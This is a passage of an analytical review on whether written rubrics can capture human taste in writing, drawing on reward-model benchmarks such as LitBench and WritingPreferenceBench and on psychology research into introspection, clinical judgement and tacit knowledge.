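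Four scalar reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen language models acting as judges, told to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9%. Scalar reward models can reach 95% on the parts of RewardBench that test safety, factual accuracy and instruction following, so Ying and colleagues conclude that these models have mostly learned to detect errors.

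That is probably right, but the figures need care. One of the four reward models was built for mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A third model, based on Mistral, reached 62.6% in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. The extreme swings between genres are also less alarming than they seem. Ying and colleagues emphasize the mathematics model's score of only 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but that column appears to rest on about 11 pairs, since almost every score in it is a multiple of one-eleventh.

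The benchmark doesn't control length as well as Ying and colleagues claim. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words, compared with 840 for the others. A reward model that favored long texts would have scored higher as a result, so a bias toward length can't explain the low scores. More plausible explanations are the lack of errors in the texts and the fact that these models had never been trained for this sort of writing.

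In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes for human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum that Spangher and colleagues also studied. They paired two stories only if the more popular one had been posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

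A Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 pairs of stories, picked the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%, and the smallest judges in 58% to 60%.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 78% (best, trained on story votes) | 52.7% (average, not trained for the task) |
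| Prompted judges | 73% (best) | 53.9% (average) |
| Reward models that reason before judging | 72% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

The controls mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on 395,000 pairs without the rule about timing, and its accuracy leveled off at 65%. With more than a million pairs that followed the timing rule but weren't balanced for length, its accuracy leveled off at 70%, and it usually scored the longer story higher. The same model beat both results when trained on the much smaller set of controlled pairs. Part of the apparent success of a reward model trained on raw votes therefore comes from timing and length, and a rubric shouldn't be expected to match that part.

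Even with those controls, the trained model leads the best judge by five points. The judge had some help from written criteria, since the team tried prompts that listed qualities such as imagery, tension and originality. The team also tried prompts that asked which story Reddit users would vote for, and kept the prompt that worked best for each family of models. The five points roughly measure what training on votes adds to a capable judge with general instructions. Part of that gain will come from learning the taste of one forum, whose users tend to be educated, middle-aged men.

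Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. People preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%, a narrow margin for the best and worst of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's picks were no better than chance. So the reward model had learned something about taste that Claude lacked, and it carried over to stories by language models and to readers outside the forum.

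Results from the two benchmarks conflict on whether reasoning helps a model judge writing. Ying and colleagues stress the 81.8% reached by a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, but that is one model's result in English. Two similar models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average across all three models and both languages is about 65%. Reasoning did not consistently help general language models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English with extended reasoning, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without it.

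On LitBench, a reward model that only named the better story also reached 78% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained it to explain its choice first. This isn't good evidence that taste is hard to explain, because the explanations came from GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70% of the time when used as a judge. The reward model may have learned GPT-4.1's taste along with its explanations. Explanations written by the voters could have had a different effect.

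*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, also finds that scalar models do better on writing. A recent Skywork model scored 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning tasks, while a reward model that generates text to reach its verdict scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. The paper suggests that differences in formatting and phrasing distract such models in long texts. These results suggest that the preferences a model was trained on matter more than whether it reasons in words.

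Some of what the LitBench model learned can be described in familiar terms. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Many of the losing stories felt dry or were confusing. One science-fiction story had too many characters for its length, a flaw that a rubric could easily penalize. It would be much harder to write a criterion that separates the queen's absurd politeness from an equally unexpected joke that isn't funny.

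### Novelty depends on other texts

A judge can find a story's voice, rhythm and twist in the text, even if no criterion in these studies specifies when they work. Novelty depends on what other stories have done, so a judge that reads one story at a time can't apply even a clear criterion such as "Uses a premise that nobody on this forum has used before".

Five of the 89 measurements in Spangher's appendix concern how a text relates to other texts, such as whether a joke relies on a move that regular readers would find overused. None worked as a criterion for individual texts. The judge decided that 99% of the jokes relied on such a move, which makes the criterion useless for choosing between them.

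When judging academic papers, the criteria model apparently gave too much credit for claims of novelty. Among rejected papers that it overrated, 39% had the word "novel" in the abstract, compared with 28% of similar rejected papers that it predicted correctly. Among accepted papers that it underrated, the word was less common than usual.

The full model has an advantage here because it trains on many texts from the same community and can learn which ideas are common there. A judge has only general knowledge, which is enough for some comparisons. It could reliably identify when a story's ending depends on a reference that readers must already know, presumably because its training data included the same well-known works. But it would need to see earlier stories from a forum to recognize a premise that is common there and rare elsewhere, and better wording in the criteria wouldn't supply that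 information.

Spangher and colleagues measure familiarity only for jokes, with a score for stock jokes that they treat as a spurious feature. They leave open whether familiarity reflects taste or just what people have been exposed to. But someone who votes down a joke after hearing it for the fifth time is expressing a real preference. Correcting for the score would then remove part of that preference, along with the only form of novelty the team managed to measure.

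## How well people can state the reasons for their own judgements

Nobody asked the readers of r/WritingPrompts why they had voted as they did. Asking them might not reveal the missing criteria, because people's explanations of their own judgements can be wrong, and giving an explanation can change the judgement. Psychologists have studied both problems in experiments that, unlike a vote on a story, allowed some independent check on what people said or chose.

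### What a formula leaves out of a judgement

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients seemed. They based their ratings on each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

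For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores, choosing the weights to reproduce that psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula still did better than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons. The margins were small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

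An equation shows where the difference comes from:

formula's accuracy − psychologist's accuracy = G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

R_s measures how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and R_e measures how closely the best possible weighted sum reproduces the diagnoses. G is the correlation between these two sums. C is the correlation between the part of the ratings that the formula doesn't reproduce and the part of the diagnoses that the best sum doesn't reproduce. The first term is the gain from applying the same weights every time, and the second is the loss from dropping any sound judgement that a weighted sum can't express.

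On average, R_s was 0.77, R_e 0.46, G 0.68 and C 0.08, which makes the benefit about 0.072 and the loss about 0.045. An R_s of 0.77 means the formula leaves about 40% of the variation in a psychologist's ratings unexplained. Because C is so low, this 40% had very little to do with the patients' actual diagnoses, so any clinical intuition in it added little accuracy. Some of it must have been inconsistency, since boredom, fatigue and distraction lead people to rate the same results differently on different days.

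Some of it may also have come from mistaken rules that a psychologist applied consistently. In a preference judgement, such a rule would count as taste, because there is no diagnosis to check it against.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reversed the result. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, against 0.33 for a formula fitted to those ratings. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency that the formula would otherwise remove, and C rose to 0.13. The psychologists apparently shared a little knowledge that a weighted sum couldn't express. They might still be able to state it, for example as a rule that one score matters only when another is high. MMPI specialists believed that such combinations were important.

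Goldberg's result is a reason for caution when comparing criteria with the choices themselves, because some of the disagreement may be noise. It matters less when comparing a criteria model with a model trained on choices, because neither can predict the random part of a new vote.

The formulas' success also carries over to writing only to a limited extent. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes argues for such formulas where both the outcome and the predictors are numerical. The psychologists received 11 numbers for each patient, but somebody has to judge a short story's rhythm before it has a score.

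### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 people in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

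In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned this pair were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the words, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

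People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these features had made them dislike the teacher, when his coldness had actually changed how they saw the features.

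Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer the causes of their judgements from general beliefs about what usually causes such judgements, much as an outsider would, rather than observing them. People's explanations are therefore right when the real cause is also the plausible one.

The reasons people give can reflect their beliefs about why people like an answer, which weakens some of the evidence for criteria extracted from preference data. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, GPT-4o's reasons may simply have matched the beliefs of the people who checked them. Even the annotators' explanations of their own choices, which Movva and colleagues used as a check, could partly reflect such beliefs.

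However, a cause can be stated even when the people it influenced fail to report it. "It was on the right" is a clear explanation, and the researchers found it by comparing choices across positions. Similarly, a criterion extracted from many choices may correctly describe something that none of the people choosing could have reported. Position was also clearly a spurious feature, since the stockings were identical.

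Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position caused people's choices. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched their choice to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last. Following this rule would lead them to choose a pair on the right, but asking them about position would not reveal the rule.

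A philosopher commenting on their article adds that the experiment almost forced people to give a false explanation, because the stockings were identical and any reason based on quality had to be wrong. Concluding from this that people can't report their reasons would be like judging color vision in dim light. Some preference pairs resemble the stockings, such as the two hydration answers in RubricBench that both met every criterion. Others differ in an obvious way, and people may explain those choices quite accurately.

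Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the measure of what people can report. But they think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the way the mind is organized makes it likely that what influences a judgement will differ from what people report. It is hard to tell from the 1977 experiments how often this happens in ordinary choices, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

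### When giving reasons changes the preference

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, people gave their reasons after choosing. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked for the reasons first. They had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared the students' ratings with those of trained experts. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, drawn from a book by Newell and Shanks, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each of the five jams before rating them. The other half wrote about their choice of university subject.

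The jam ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who had. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are less useful for judging quality, and that people then base their preferences on those criteria. Someone might write about a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe, and then rate the jam accordingly.

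A second experiment, in which 243 students chose university courses, is even more relevant to rubrics. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Evaluating many attributes seemed to make people's judgements more moderate, so they distinguished less between the courses. A long rubric could similarly make it harder for a human annotator to notice the most important difference among many small ones.

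Newell and Shanks see several problems with the usual interpretation of the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The experts also had a vocabulary for describing jam that the students lacked. The students' reasons closely matched their own later ratings, so they could explain the preferences they ended up with.

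Agreement with experts may not be the right test of a preference, since a student who likes a jam that experts consider poor hasn't made a mistake. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people might form better-informed attitudes by thinking about their reasons, but still expect this to do harm in some cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences without it.

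If annotators have to explain a choice before making it, they may favor responses whose merits are easy to describe. This would matter for preference data even if the choices improved. Written criteria would then predict the recorded choices well, partly because asking for reasons had removed the preferences that are hard to state. Forum votes avoid this problem because readers don't have to justify them. Researchers could measure the effect by having two groups choose between the same responses, with only one group writing reasons first.

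### Marking with criteria fixed in advance

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that a list of criteria can't fully determine the mark a teacher gives. A teacher may think an essay is outstanding overall even though it does only moderately well on the listed criteria, or mediocre even though it scores highly on each one. While reading, teachers also notice qualities that matter in a particular essay but aren't on the list.

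Markers can often state these emerging criteria easily once they have seen the work. Jia and colleagues' judge likewise predicted people's choices better with criteria it wrote after seeing the answers. Sadler's argument is therefore strongest against rubrics fixed in advance, and it doesn't show that markers rely on something they could never put into words.

The main reply is that rubrics help markers to agree. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed the research in *The use of scoring rubrics* and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when they are specific to the topic and come with example answers or training for markers. This benefits students, whose marks shouldn't depend on who reads their essays.

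But agreement between markers doesn't answer Sadler's objection, because two people who follow the same incomplete list can agree on a mark that both would reject if they judged the essay as a whole. In the RubricBench experiment, for instance, people often chose the wrong response when they followed Gemini's criteria. Like WritingPreferenceBench's annotators, markers seem to need examples and training to learn what a rubric's words mean.

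Food-safety inspectors have the same difficulty with a legal code. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment in King County, Washington, in which pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurants, recorded violations separately, and then discussed their differences. They disagreed more often than not, although they saw the same kitchens and applied the same written rules. Reviewing each other's work appeared to make the inspectors more consistent.

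The disagreements also showed which rules were hard to apply, and the health department could write more guidance on those. So some of what the code left out could be put into words, but only after the inspectors discovered that they had been reading it differently. A researcher who tested the code with only one inspector could not have seen these differences.

### Knowledge not yet stated and knowledge held by a group

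Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" covers several of these cases. His own example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. He considered the objection that police can help a witness describe a face by offering pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replied that the witness still can't explain how they match the remembered face to the pictures.

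A bank of 1,024 criteria, like the one Sun and colleagues built, is a similar collection. It can bring out a preference that nobody would have described unaided, but a judge still has to recognize what fits each criterion, as with the word *concise* in the wine example. On Polanyi's view, adding criteria can help people put more into words, but they still need this kind of recognition.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separates knowledge that people could state but haven't from knowledge that belongs to a group. He calls the first *relational* because whether it gets stated depends on relations between people. Someone may keep it secret or not realize that others lack it. The rest breaks in RubricBench's walking tour are a simple example. If a gap consists of relational knowledge, asking more people or showing them more answers should reduce it.

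*Collective* knowledge is harder to write down because it depends on taking part in a community whose practices keep changing. Collins's example is driving in traffic, which involves knowing how local drivers behave. Knowing which jokes have become stale on a forum seems similar.

Spangher and colleagues found larger gaps between their full and criteria models when more people took part in the judgement, which they consider consistent with Collins's idea. Goldberg's results from pooling psychologists' judgements suggest another possible explanation. With more judges, individual inconsistencies cancel out, so a model can more easily detect any shared preference that the criteria miss. The gap could then grow even if the larger group had no additional knowledge of its own. Comparing votes by random subsets of different sizes from the same readers, with the texts and criteria unchanged, would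 show how much of the growth comes from averaging.

### Users' descriptions of themselves

Researchers can also ask chatbot users what they want in general, before the users choose between any answers. The PRISM dataset contains preferences from more than a thousand people, who also introduced themselves and said what they wanted from a language model. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave this information to GPT-4 Turbo and had it predict individual users' choices. It was right about 57% of the time, only seven points above chance.

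Kim and colleagues then infer a user's preferences from the user's choices. Their method, Drift, starts with about 40 attributes that someone has already named, such as "concise", "emotional" and "old-fashioned". For each attribute, Drift uses a small language model to calculate how much more probable a response becomes when the model's instructions ask for that attribute, with a line such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". An attribute gets a positive weight if the responses the user chose show it more strongly than the ones the user rejected, and a negative weight if they show it less. The larger the average difference, the larger the weight.

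Drift reached about 70% accuracy for one PRISM user after learning from 50 pairs. It can use only the listed attributes and a weight for each, so at least part of that user's taste could be described in ordinary words. The 57% and 70% figures aren't directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues don't report how many users or pairs the 57% figure covers. But together they suggest that a poor self-description may leave out things that someone else could state after seeing the person's choices.

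People can also explain the weights in the way that Nisbett and Wilson warned about. One user, who said they used language models only to learn languages, had a high weight for "concise" and negative weights for "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb". Kim and colleagues point out that the last three could get in the way of learning a language. That is plausible, but a preference for proverbs would have been just as easy to explain, since proverbs are a common way to teach idioms. A better test would be to have people predict the weights from the self-description before seeing them.

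Kim and colleagues present the 57% result as suggestive rather than as a full analysis. They say that users' stated preferences may not be enough to explain their choices, or may conflict with them. Users in PRISM also may not have followed their self-descriptions when they chose between answers.

The low figure could have other causes. A few sentences about someone's life and general tastes contain far less information about a particular answer than a rubric written for that prompt. GPT-4 Turbo may have applied the descriptions badly, and users may have been inconsistent. Kim and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4 Turbo predicted the same choices without the self-descriptions, so it's unclear whether the descriptions helped at all. There is also no measure of how often users would repeat their own choices. If they repeated only 65% of them, for instance, 57% would be a much better result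 than it looks.
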